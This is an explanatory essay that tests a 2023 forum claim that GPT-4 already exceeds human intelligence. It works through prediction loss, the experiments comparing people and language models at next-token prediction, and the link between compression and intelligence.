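# Does GPT-4 already exceed human intelligence when measured objectively?

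## The claim and the background it needs

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict and write text from an enormous number of examples. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. People soon began comparing it with humans, mostly by giving it human exams and similar tests, and it did very well in some subjects and badly in others. A short forum post from April 2023 argued that human tests are the wrong way to measure its intelligence, and that an objective measure would put GPT-4 well ahead of people.

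According to a listing in *EA Organization Updates* (2023), Ward A posted "Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive" on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about the risks of AI, on 11 April 2023, four weeks after GPT-4's release. Ward A opens by claiming that GPT-4 is "arguably way past human intelligence already" if one measures intelligence objectively, and adds that this is perhaps still true when one allows for generality, the breadth of things a system can do.

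In the post's second line, the author applies the claim to AI risk. Many people fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, would wipe out humanity. The author addresses one version of that fear, in which dangerous abilities such as planning, or reflecting on one's own values, appear just as a system passes the human level of cognitive power. If "human level" there means a point on an objective scale, then GPT-4 has already passed it and humanity is still here, and people who hold that version should take that into account. The argument does not apply to someone whose fear is based on what an AI can actually do in the world.

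Ward A hedges all of this with "arguably" and "perhaps", ends the main argument with "unless I'm just confused", and asks readers in a footnote whether they know a good definition of generality. Ward A's forum profile describes a habit of sharing weird ideas "without worrying about being wrong or justifying them", so it would be unfair to hold the post to the standard of a research paper. But the post does contain a real argument, and a few technical ideas are enough to follow it.

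### How a language model learns, and how people test it

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so a rare name may take two or three. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. To generate text, a separate procedure picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay by the prominent AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, notes that people use "GPT" to mean either the predictor alone or the predictor combined with this procedure. The forum post is about the predictor alone.

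Prediction loss is the usual score for a predictor. It is the model's average surprise at the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token N)]

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the true token before seeing it. Researchers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower values are better.

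The post has an example sentence that will do for a calculation: "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", with "Kenya" to follow. Take just three of its tokens, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model gives "rainy" a probability of 1/32, "capital" 1/8 and "Kenya" 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, which measure surprise in bits, the three surprises are 5, 3 and 1. Their average, the loss, is 3 bits. Perplexity turns the loss back into a number of options: 2 to the power 3 is 8, so the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. (Published figures mostly use natural logarithms, which change the loss figure and leave the perplexity the same.)

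The model could now improve in one of two ways. It could become certain of "Kenya", or it could raise the probability of "rainy" from 1/32 to 1/16. Either change removes 1 bit of surprise and lowers the average to about 2.67. Most people would say that the first model had learned a fact of geography and that the second had become slightly better at guessing the weather in stories, but the loss is the same. Much of the forum post depends on this arithmetic.

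Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, drives that number down. The training program runs the model over a very large body of text, computes the loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the true tokens a slightly higher probability. It repeats this with more text a great many times.

Post-training then shapes the raw predictor into an assistant or a problem solver. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. Because post-training deliberately favours what people want, it does not weight tokens equally, and a footnote to the post limits its claim about equal weighting to pretraining. GPT-4 went through both pretraining and post-training, and later models have had much more post-training. A reader who reviewed Yudkowsky's essay in 2024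 thought that RLHF and synthetic data had already made the powers of a pure text predictor an "academic" question.

A benchmark is a test for AI systems, normally a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The EA Forum's *AI benchmarks* page says benchmarks are meant to measure the progress of AI capabilities and check for traits that might pose safety risks. Many benchmarks are human-centred, meaning that their designers chose tasks people find important or hard, and AI results are usually compared with human ones. OpenAI's launch text for GPT-4, quoted in *AI 4 Introducing GPT 4*, describes a variety of benchmarks along with simulated human exams. For the Olympiads and the free-response questions of the American Advanced Placement exams, OpenAI used the most recent public papers. For others, it bought practice exams from the 2022–2023 editions.

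Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark released in early 2025, shows how much selection can go into such a test. It has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2026), its makers first tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model could answer. The test therefore includes only questions that experts thought worth asking and that the models of the day failed, which excludes anything those models already did better than experts.

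### The argument step by step

The post runs to only a few paragraphs and does not number its premises. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Language models already beat people at predicting text. The post dates this to GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019.
2. Pretraining gives every token the same weight. It does not favour the tokens that people care about.
3. GPT-4 nevertheless rivals people at the tasks on which they work hardest.
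4. So human-centred tests understate GPT-4's intelligence and its generality.
5. So on an objective scale GPT-4 is probably past human intelligence.

Premise 1 can be tested by experiment. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports an experiment that supports it, in which people did worse than even a small model. Ward A allows that people might still predict better than GPT-2 on a limited set of tokens, those they have filtered very heavily for what matters to them. These include "Kenya" but not "rainy", and people write their benchmarks about things like "Kenya".

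Premise 3 is easier to dispute, because "rivals" could mean matching typical people or the best specialists, on a few tasks or on nearly all of them. The post illustrates the premise with a science fiction author who aims only to write better stories and ends up rivalling top scientists in every field as a side effect. GPT-4 was nowhere near that standard in most sciences. Yudkowsky, who thought predicting text was a harder task than being a human, still wrote that GPT-4 was "not as smart as a human in many ways". Ward A also reported struggling to get creative work out of GPT-4, but suspected that the cause might be a tendency to stick to the training data rather than a lack of ability. Ward A therefore thought the models should be judged by how smart they are at their smartest. That is a defensible way to look for hidden ability, but a fair comparison would have to judge people by their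 best moments too.

The comparison to a science fiction author is also slightly misleading because writing stories and doing science are separate pursuits. A novelist who became a great physicist on the side would be astonishing. But a language model trains to predict internet text, which includes papers, textbooks and news reports, so the tasks people value are a small part of what it trains on.

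The best part of the post's argument survives this correction. A model has limited capacity, and in pretraining GPT-4 had to use it on recipes, match reports, poetry and weather as well as chemistry, with no extra reward for chemistry. If it still matched people at chemistry, it presumably has a great deal of other skill that no chemistry exam can measure. This is how the post gets from premises 1 to 3 to premise 4. How far this holds for GPT-4 as released depends on how much of its performance at valued tasks came from pretraining and how much from post-training, which did aim at those tasks.

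### A weak reading and a strong one

Premises 4 and 5 are very different claims. The post can be read weakly, as saying that human tests understate the model's intelligence, or strongly, as saying that the model is more intelligent than humans. The weak reading is enough to justify the title, but the post's central claim is the strong one.

Some respectable sources take a position close to the weak reading. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that human tests can mislead when applied to machines. The tests' designers wanted to distinguish between people or judge whether someone was fit for a task, and they could assume that every test-taker shared the basic features of human intelligence. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) goes further and argues that there is not enough theoretical or empirical basis for treating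 benchmark scores as measures of human-like traits such as intelligence.

According to both of these, human tests *mis*measure AI, but the error could go in either direction. A person who passes a law exam can almost always also hold a sensible conversation with a client and remember it the next day, so examiners don't test for those abilities. A model might pass the exam without them, and its score would then overstate its ability. Concluding that the tests understate AI requires premises 1 to 3, or something like them.

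The OECD's point also counts against the post's argument in a way that its author does not discuss. Tests designed to separate people from one another leave out abilities that every healthy adult has, such as recognising faces or crossing a cluttered room, because everybody would get full marks. Human tests therefore omit much of what people can do, as well as much of what GPT-4 can do, so the omissions on the model's side cannot settle the comparison by themselves.

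This is why the strong reading does not follow from the weak one. Suppose a kitchen scale reads low by some unknown amount and shows 900 grams for a bag of flour. The bag weighs more than 900 grams, but we can't conclude from this that it outweighs a second bag if the scale reads low for that one too. Comparing GPT-4 with people requires a better measure, and the post needs two things to build one.

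The claim needs an objective measure of intelligence, meaning one whose definition does not mention humans, their tasks or their scores. Prediction loss is a possible candidate because its formula does not mention humans, but humans wrote nearly all of the text used to compute it. In discussion, the author suggested a measure based on how efficiently a mind narrows down a search space, but called the notion fuzzy. Without a measure, the strong claim is also very hard to test. One reader objected that such a brilliant model would surely have produced some recognisable work of genius. The author replied that people couldn't recognise genius in domains they do not understand or care about. That may well be true, but it also means that failure at a task people do understand would not count against the claim.

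The other is an account of generality. The word "past" suggests that minds can be ranked on a single scale, but the author accepted in the same discussion that intelligence has more than one dimension. If GPT-4 is better at predicting text and people are better at carrying out a plan over several months, somebody has to decide which kinds of task to count and how much weight to give each. The post offers no rule for this, and Ward A admits to not yet having "a principled way of measuring" generality. The post falls back on an intuition about competence at a wide range of tasks in "the mammal domain", which the author immediately compares to the notion of intelligence people had when they thought birds were dumb. So the author has not yet argued for the words "perhaps even after taking generality into account". Discussions of AGI have the same problem. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial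 General Intelligence When We See It?* reports that people variously define AGI by benchmark scores, internal workings, economic impact or "vibes", and concludes that they have to agree on the concept before they can measure it.

GPT-4 is now an old model. The leading systems of late 2026 carry out long pieces of work and solve research problems that were well beyond it. But a model that gets nearly everything right on a human test has reached the top of that test's scale, so its score can no longer show how far it surpasses people, or in what ways. In 2023, listing the many exams GPT-4 failed was still enough to answer the claim. As models improve, the old tests become less informative, and a comparison with people depends more on the measure and the account of generality that the post was missing.

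## Are language models better than people at predicting text?

The post's first premise is that language models already predict text better than people do, which Ward A dates to GPT-2. The claim is surprising at first because GPT-2 wrote noticeably less coherent text than most people can. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, working mostly at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, tested it in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). They had people and models predict the same web text and compared their first guesses and their perplexity. A journal published a revised version in 2024, with extra checks that somewhat weakened the conclusion.

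### Guessing the next token

Sixty people were paid $30 an hour to play the first game. They were staff or advisers of the lab, or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. Each player worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. At each step, the player guessed the most likely next token and then saw the right answer.

The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% of them right. On the same text, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, got 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

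The models might have had an unfair advantage if they had already seen these pages in training. To check, the team tested three of them on passages from their training data and on passages held back from it. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so memorisation explains very little of the gap.

Tokens are a more serious problem. People think in words, but a player of this game has to guess whether the next unit is a whole word or only the first piece of a long name. The website accepted only real tokens, and Shlegeris and colleagues excluded the 6.3% of cases where no player could enter the answer, such as a line break. When they recounted using only whole-word tokens, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably, but they could not tell why. Players may have been struggling with word fragments, but the filter also removed many rare names, and models are probably much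 better than people at those.

This recount affected the conclusion. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues thought that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, but not substantially larger models. In the journal version, they say that practised people might beat GPT-2-small, the smallest GPT-2, or even a model about ten times its size, but that even the best humans are very unlikely to beat much larger ones. One of the researchers later wrote on the forum that the original results had been slightly overstated and that peer review had caught it. So the date given in the post may be a little early, at least for the smallest GPT-2, but by GPT-3 the gap was very large.

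### How to get a perplexity out of a person

First guesses leave out most of what a language model does. If the next word is "rainy", a model that gives it a probability of 1/32 and a model that gives it 1/1000 will both guess some other word and be wrong, but the first has a much lower loss. Training reduces this loss, and comparing people with models on it requires the probability a person gives to each true token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking "how likely did you think 'Kenya' was?" gives away the answer.

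The team's solution was to ask about two tokens at a time. The player reads up to 120 tokens of text and sees two candidates, one of which really came next, and says how likely it is that the first candidate is the true one. Suppose that the candidates are "Kenya" and "East", and that the player gives "Kenya" 80%. Then "East" is a quarter as likely as "Kenya" in that player's mind. Since a person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, enough of these ratios are sufficient to recover the probability of "Kenya" itself:

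1 / h(Kenya) = the sum, over every token x, of h(x) / h(Kenya)

Here h is the player's probability. If only five tokens were possible, and the player gave "Kenya" 80% against each of the other four, the sum would be 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2, so the player's probability for "Kenya" would be 1/2.

With the full vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 comparisons for each true token, nearly all of them against absurd candidates that add almost nothing to the sum. The team therefore used importance sampling, a way to estimate a long sum from a few of its terms. One draws the terms that are likely to be large more often, then corrects for having favoured them. GPT-2-small drew the rival tokens, each with its own probability g(x), and the correction was to divide by that probability:

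1 / h(Kenya) ≈ the average, over the tokens drawn, of [h(x) / h(Kenya)] / g(x)

Suppose that in the five-token example GPT-2-small gives "Kenya" a probability of 1/2 and each of the other tokens 1/8. If "Kenya" is drawn, the term is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2. If any other token is drawn, the term is 1/4 divided by 1/8, which is also 2. Every draw gives the right answer because the person's probabilities happen to match GPT-2-small's. The more the two sets of probabilities differ, the more the terms vary and the more draws are needed for a good average. Repeating this over many passages and averaging the logarithms gives a human loss, and from that a human perplexity.

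Using a model to draw the rivals caused another problem. A player who thought GPT-2-small's suggestions were as good as real text would answer 50% every time, which would reveal nothing about the player's own expectations. The team therefore weighted the scoring by GPT-2-small's probabilities, so that players scored highest by reporting the plain ratio. It also told players to imagine that the rival was a random token.

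In a study reported by Shlegeris and colleagues in 2022, 54 people made 1,640 comparisons covering 120 true tokens. They did worse than GPT-2-small, and worse even than a tiny two-layer model built for the comparison.

The paper charts the human perplexity without giving a number, but the team's forum write-up puts it above the range implied by Claude Shannon's estimate from around 1950. Shannon, a mathematician, used his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver as guessers and estimated the uncertainty of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The web tokens in the paper's experiment average 4.5 characters, so Shannon's range comes to between 2.7 and 5.9 bits per token, or a perplexity of about 7 to 60. On a similar collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had one of about 12.

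The possible errors are large, and they do not all favour the same side. The chart's error bars cover only the random error from using as few as 120 true tokens. Another error makes people look better than they are. A person sometimes finds a token plausible that GPT-2-small would almost never propose. That token should add a very large term to the average, but it usually won't appear in about ten draws per passage, so the estimated perplexity is too low. When the team tested the method on models whose true loss they knew, it underestimated the loss by at most half a bit, a factor of about 1.4 in perplexity. That test used around 40 draws, so the error in the human figure could be larger, and correcting it would put people further behind.

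Other errors make people score worse than they should. The scoring rule is sound, but some players found it confusing. They also had only eleven answers to choose from, between 1% and 99%. If someone gave "Kenya" 99% against each of 50,000 tokens, the formula would give it a probability of only about 1/506, because the small ratios add up. The sampling rarely draws absurd alternatives, so the actual error is smaller, and the team also scored the models with their answers rounded to the same eleven steps. But people are bad at fine-grained probabilities, and Shlegeris and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the result. The experiment is reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but it doesn't show exactly how high.

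### Earlier figures that put people ahead

Before this experiment, a common view was that people still predicted text better than GPT-3. It came largely from a 2020 presentation by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which gave a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 paper by Shen and others, in which people rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human) but did not predict any text. Shen's team divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s, fitted a cubic curve to the results for their language models, and extended it far beyond those models to get a "human" perplexity. The best of the models was small and of an older type, and a cubic curve can take almost any value outside the data it was fitted to. The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different collections of text, though that mattered much less.

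OpenAI had also reported that people have a perplexity of 1 to 2 on a test called LAMBADA, compared with 3 for GPT-3. It cited no source for the human figure, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect it was an educated guess based on how the test's makers built it. LAMBADA asks for single words that a reader can work out only from a broad stretch of context. Most tokens in ordinary web text are very different, so even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how well people predict that text.

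*Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (Goldstein, Zada and colleagues, 2022), a neuroscience study, provides a better comparison. The researchers had people guess all 5,113 words of a 30-minute podcast story, with fifty people guessing each word. Participants guessed whole words and the researchers corrected their spelling, so tokens were not an obstacle. The average person got 28% right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the".

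GPT-2 got 36%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite both figures but describe the 28% as the fifty people's score as a group. It is the average of their individual scores. In the study, the most popular human guess and GPT-2's guess were both right for 27.6% of the words, only the human guess was right for 9.2%, and only GPT-2's for 8.4%. The group's most popular guesses were therefore right about 37% of the time, about the same as GPT-2's.

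GPT-2 clearly beat a typical person, and fifty people voting together matched it. The people saw at most ten words at a time, while GPT-2 could use up to 1,024 tokens, but most of the people had listened to the earlier parts of the story. A spoken story also contains fewer of the odd names and formats that are common on the web, which probably helped the people.

### The Nairobi sentence in numbers

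Ward A's example shows why people can know the important word in a sentence and still predict the sentence worse than a model does. The table below gives invented probabilities for "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of Kenya", starting from the second word and counting each word and the comma as one token. The model's probabilities for "rainy", "capital" and "Kenya" come from the earlier calculation, and the person is completely certain of "Kenya".

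| Token to predict | Model's probability | Model's surprise (bits) | Person's probability | Person's surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| a | 1/8 | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
| rainy | 1/32 | 5 | 1/128 | 7 |
| day | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| in | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Nairobi | 1/1024 | 10 | 1/4096 | 12 |
| , (comma) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| capital | 1/8 | 3 | 1/16 | 4 |
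| of | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Kenya | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **31** | | **40** |

The model averages about 2.8 bits per token, a perplexity of 7, and the person averages about 3.6 bits, a perplexity of 12. The person does better on "Kenya", but gains only 1 bit there and loses 10 bits over eight dull tokens. The model would score better overall even with almost no knowledge of African capitals. If it gave "Kenya" a probability of 1/256, its total would rise to 38 bits, and the person would win only if that probability fell below 1/1024.

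Even a person who knows the next token for certain can beat the model by only as many bits as the model loses on that token. A model that gives "Kenya" a probability of 99% loses about 0.015 bits, so the person can gain almost nothing. Most sentences also don't end in the name of a country that everyone knows.

### Facts and memory

The post concedes that people might still be better at predicting tokens like "Kenya". That probably overestimates people, because names and facts turn out to be one of the models' greatest strengths. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) gives the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where the next word is "Tupelo". Many readers never learned this or have forgotten it, while a large model has very likely learned it in training.

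People read a word faster when they expect it, so reading times give an indirect measure of their predictions. For years, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better, but from around 2022 the best predictors began to match them less well. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain et al., 2024) found that GPT-2-small matched reading times better than the more powerful GPT-J and GPT-3 did. The stronger models easily predict many words that readers do not, such as proper names like "Tupelo", and this mismatch is worse in larger models.

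Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on as many as 15 trillion, 150,000 times more. Models also keep an exact record of the text they are given. When a passage repeats, they predict the second copy almost perfectly, unlike people. If a minor character in a long novel returns after several chapters, a model still has access to the name, but a reader may well have forgotten it.

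Premise 1 is only about who predicts text better, so it isn't affected by the objection that the contest is unfair because the models have read more and forgotten less. Nobody would disqualify a doctor from a diagnosis contest for having read more medicine. The models' advantage is a good reason not to call them better *learners*, but how much data they need is a separate question. It also suggests that a good part of their lead comes from storage, whereas the post's later steps depend on the lead coming from something more like intelligence.

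People do set the standard in prediction tests that ask what other people would guess. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", each completed by at least 100 people. Larger models matched the human answers better, but the best of them gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of the people had chosen. Ilia (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, also found that GPT-2, BLOOM and ChatGPT matched the spread of human guesses rather poorly. These results do not contradict premise 1, because authors often choose a different word from the obvious one that people tend to guess, and a model that predicts authors well should allow for that.

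None of these experiments included GPT-4. But it was a later and stronger model than GPT-3, so in its pretrained form it almost certainly predicted web text far better than a typical person. Oh and Linzen treat it as established that the models of 2026 predict text better than people, and they discuss how to remove this advantage so that psychologists can use the models to study readers.

### Is it a fair contest?

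People call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years and are the best of a large population. A forum reader rightly pointed out that nobody has trained like that for next-token prediction, so five hours of practice by some lab staff cannot tell us much about the human limit. One of the researchers replied with a guess that the best humans would still be worse than GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2. The evidence therefore firmly supports "superhuman" only in the sense of beating typical people, though the seven long-term players' scores show no sign of untapped talent.

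Another reader thought the measure was misleading because we want language models to write. A tennis robot reaches human level when it can win matches, even if it can't predict a professional's next muscle movement. On this view, the test should be whether a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's, and GPT-2 would have failed it badly. Shlegeris and colleagues agree that skill at predicting text doesn't imply skill at writing it, or the reverse. They point out that a writer needs to find only one good way to continue, but a predictor has to assign the right probability to every way that anyone might continue, including habits of spelling and punctuation that no reader cares about. This explains how GPT-2 could predict text well but write poorly. The writing test is also flawed, because if the goal is to produce exactly what humans produce, humans are perfect at it by definition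 and no machine could be superhuman.

The longest dispute was about the interface. One commenter argued that the people and the models had not done the same task. A model receives tokens directly and trained on nothing else, while a person has to read a screen, work out an unfamiliar game and turn a vague expectation into a deliberate answer. The commenter said a language model in a robot body would score zero if it had to use the same website. The brain may well predict words unconsciously and much more accurately than a person can report, but measuring that would require recording from the brain. Until then, the commenter thought, the best guide to human prediction is what people can do with language, such as reading, writing and mathematics, and by that standard people were at least level with the models of the time.

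Another commenter replied that we say a calculator is better at arithmetic than we are, even though it doesn't read the sum off a page or use neurons. If a machine reliably gives better answers in normal use, the commenter argued, it doesn't matter that it would lose a contest that required it to write with a pencil. The first commenter answered that people want arithmetic for its own sake, whereas next-token prediction matters only as a measure of other abilities. The commenter considered it a bad measure for people, because there must be excellent proofreaders who would do terribly at this game.

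People do predict words without being asked to, as the first commenter supposed. Goldstein and colleagues also recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who were just listening to the podcast, and found signs of the coming word up to 800 milliseconds before it began. Reading times also reflect what readers expect, without any tokens, buttons or stated probabilities, and they too suggest that people find text less predictable than large models do. This evidence is indirect, since a hard sentence can slow a reader down for other reasons, but it makes a large hidden human advantage less likely.

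The calculator reply seems right about premise 1. The premise says that models predict text better than people, and they do, however each of them receives the text. But the post then uses this result as evidence of intelligence, and the calculator comparison is awkward for that argument because calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades and nobody concludes that they are smarter than we are.

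## What good prediction says about intelligence

Predicting text seems to require a broader ability than a calculator's arithmetic, since people write about almost everything. Knowing some physics helps to predict the next line of a derivation, and understanding chess helps to predict the commentary on a game. Some AI researchers therefore treat a low prediction loss as a sign of general intelligence, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. If they are right, prediction loss may be the objective measure that the strong reading of the forum post lacks.

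### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. This is his answer to the view that a model trained on human writing can at best become as smart as the people who wrote it, which one commenter on the post had heard from skilled engineers at Google.

Predicting words can be harder than producing them. Suppose somebody asks you for random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", as any child could. To do well, a predictor that has seen the first three words has to give "mongo" a high probability. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has read your whole social media history and gives it a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be about 2.3 bits, compared with about 20 bits for a predictor choosing blindly among a million invented words. Such a mind could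 imitate you very well, and it would be silly to conclude that it was only as smart as you are.

Yudkowsky also imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The page's writer only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a predictor has to factor 8633 to complete the line, which is harder. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this, and Yudkowsky does not expect a GPT to manage it either. He uses the example to argue that predicting a text can require more intelligence than its writer has.

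Ordinary writing has the same property to a lesser degree. A scientific paper may state in one sentence a result that took two years to find, and the predictor has to assign a probability to that result when it reaches the sentence. So the task has no ceiling at human level. Yudkowsky's critics in the comments accepted this, and it refutes one objection to the forum post, that human text can only produce human intelligence.

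They disagreed about what it implies for an actual model. One reply describes a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time. If a program trained on this game wins a third of its rounds, we can't infer anything about how clever it is from the difficulty of perfect play.

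Similarly, a perfect predictor of text would have to factor enormous numbers, but GPT-4 was nowhere near perfect and could lower its loss in far easier ways. The experiments with human players show that models have become better than people at predicting web text, but not that they did so by solving the hardest prediction problems. In the Nairobi example, the model outscored people by assigning slightly higher probabilities to many ordinary words.

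### Brains predict too

Yudkowsky also called it a mathematical truth that the task of a GPT is harder than being a human. The commenter who wrote the longest reply under the essay accepted the point about ceilings but rejected this comparison. Part of what a human brain does is predict what its senses will report next. Doing that perfectly would also require unlimited intelligence, because the senses can be pointed at anything in the observable universe. The commenter gave the example of a friend who analysed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider for the paper that announced the Higgs particle. That job requires a human brain to model what enormous numbers of collisions will produce after complicated detectors and computers have processed them.

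On this view, Yudkowsky compared a perfect version of the model's task with how imperfectly people perform theirs. In reality, both are limited systems that have to allocate their effort. A model with finite capacity would hardly use much of it to guess "mongo", just as sensible people don't spend their lives trying to predict lottery numbers.

I think that is the better way to see it, or at least

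 the fairer one, and it complicates the forum post's comparison. People and language models predict different things. A person who loses badly at guessing web tokens can catch a ball, which takes a good prediction of where it will be in half a second, and a model trained only on text has never had to do anything of the kind. If prediction is the measure of intelligence, somebody still has to choose the data, and choosing web text favours the system that trained on web text.

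Another commenter asked where a model's most useful thinking comes from. A model could predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives a better answer, the model's ability comes partly from predicting people and copying how they think. The commenter thought that each method was smarter in some ways, and that in the very long run a model would not need to copy. Whether a model like GPT-4 still needed to was an open empirical question. This is relevant to the forum post because a model that reasons well by reproducing human reasoning could be an excellent predictor without reasoning any better than people do.

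### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The more ambitious case for prediction as intelligence starts from the fact that predicting data and compressing it are the same problem. Compressing a message means storing it in fewer bits, from which someone else can recover it exactly.

Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have a copy of the same language model. They have already exchanged "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", and both copies give the same probabilities for the next token. To keep things small, let the model allow only four:

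| Next token | Probability | Code | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| East | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| a | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| the | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The sender transmits "0", and the receiver looks it up and writes "Kenya". No code is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. The length of each code in bits equals the token's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Without a model, the sender would need 16 bits to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000.

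Real probabilities are rarely neat fractions like these. Arithmetic coding handles them by encoding the whole message at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first token a slice as wide as its probability. It then divides the true token's slice in the same way for the second token, and so on. The final slice is as wide as the product of the true tokens' probabilities, and the sender transmits a number inside it. A narrower slice requires more digits. With the total surprise of 31 bits from the earlier table, the Nairobi sentence needs at most 33 bits, compared with 176 for eleven tokens at 16 bits each. The imaginary person in that table, with a total surprise of 40 bits, would compress the sentence slightly less well.

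Any compressor also contains a predictor. Short codes are scarce, so giving one to "Kenya" means that other tokens must have longer ones. Using 1 bit for "Kenya" amounts to predicting that it will come up half the time. Lowering the prediction loss by 10% makes the compressed file about 10% smaller.

Compression is linked to intelligence because finding a pattern saves bits. A table of the first thousand square numbers is long, but a reader who spots the rule can replace it with one line. Someone who knows geography can encode an atlas in fewer bits, and someone who understands a proof can do the same for its later steps. Compressing a large and varied text well therefore requires finding many patterns, some of them deep.

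A compressor can also save bits by storing information. A program that already contains an entire encyclopaedia can compress it to almost nothing without understanding any of it. Researchers partly guard against this by testing models on text excluded from their training data. This prevents models from copying the test text, but they can still use stored facts, such as Elvis Presley's birthplace. Oh and Linzen identified the use of such facts as a large part of the models' advantage over human readers.

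### What the experiments found

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used arithmetic coding to turn Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, into a compressor. Although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla mainly on text, the model compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 58.5% and 30.3% respectively. This is some of the best evidence that a text predictor learns more than a stock of facts. Biographical facts, for example, don't help compress a photograph, so the model had to pick up patterns from the data it was compressing.

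The result looks much less impressive as compression if one counts the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each test set was at most one gigabyte, so sending the data uncompressed would take far less space than sending the compressed data with the model. A user who already has the model can ignore its size, but someone who wants to know how much the model inferred from the test data, and how much it already contained from training, has to count it.

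*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared the average scores of about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics with how well each model compressed fresh text from the same areas. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 between bits and average score.

This supports the idea that loss measures something real, but it counts somewhat against Ward A's claim in the forum post that human-centred benchmarks miss much of a model's intelligence. In this experiment, the benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order as a measure that isn't based on human concerns. The benchmarks could still understate how intelligent all the models are, but they did not obscure which ones were better.

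Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, performed equally well on a range of tasks when they had the same pretraining loss. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold, and then began to improve. However, the models were all trained on the same body of text, with the same architecture and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Companies change all of these from one generation of models to the next, so the same loss may not indicate the same abilities across generations. Other researchers later pooled existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found that it improved predictably in only 39% of cases.

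### Loss as a yardstick in 2026

Most of these studies used small or public models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. In the same post, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared benchmark for general intelligence and agree on limits based partly on it.

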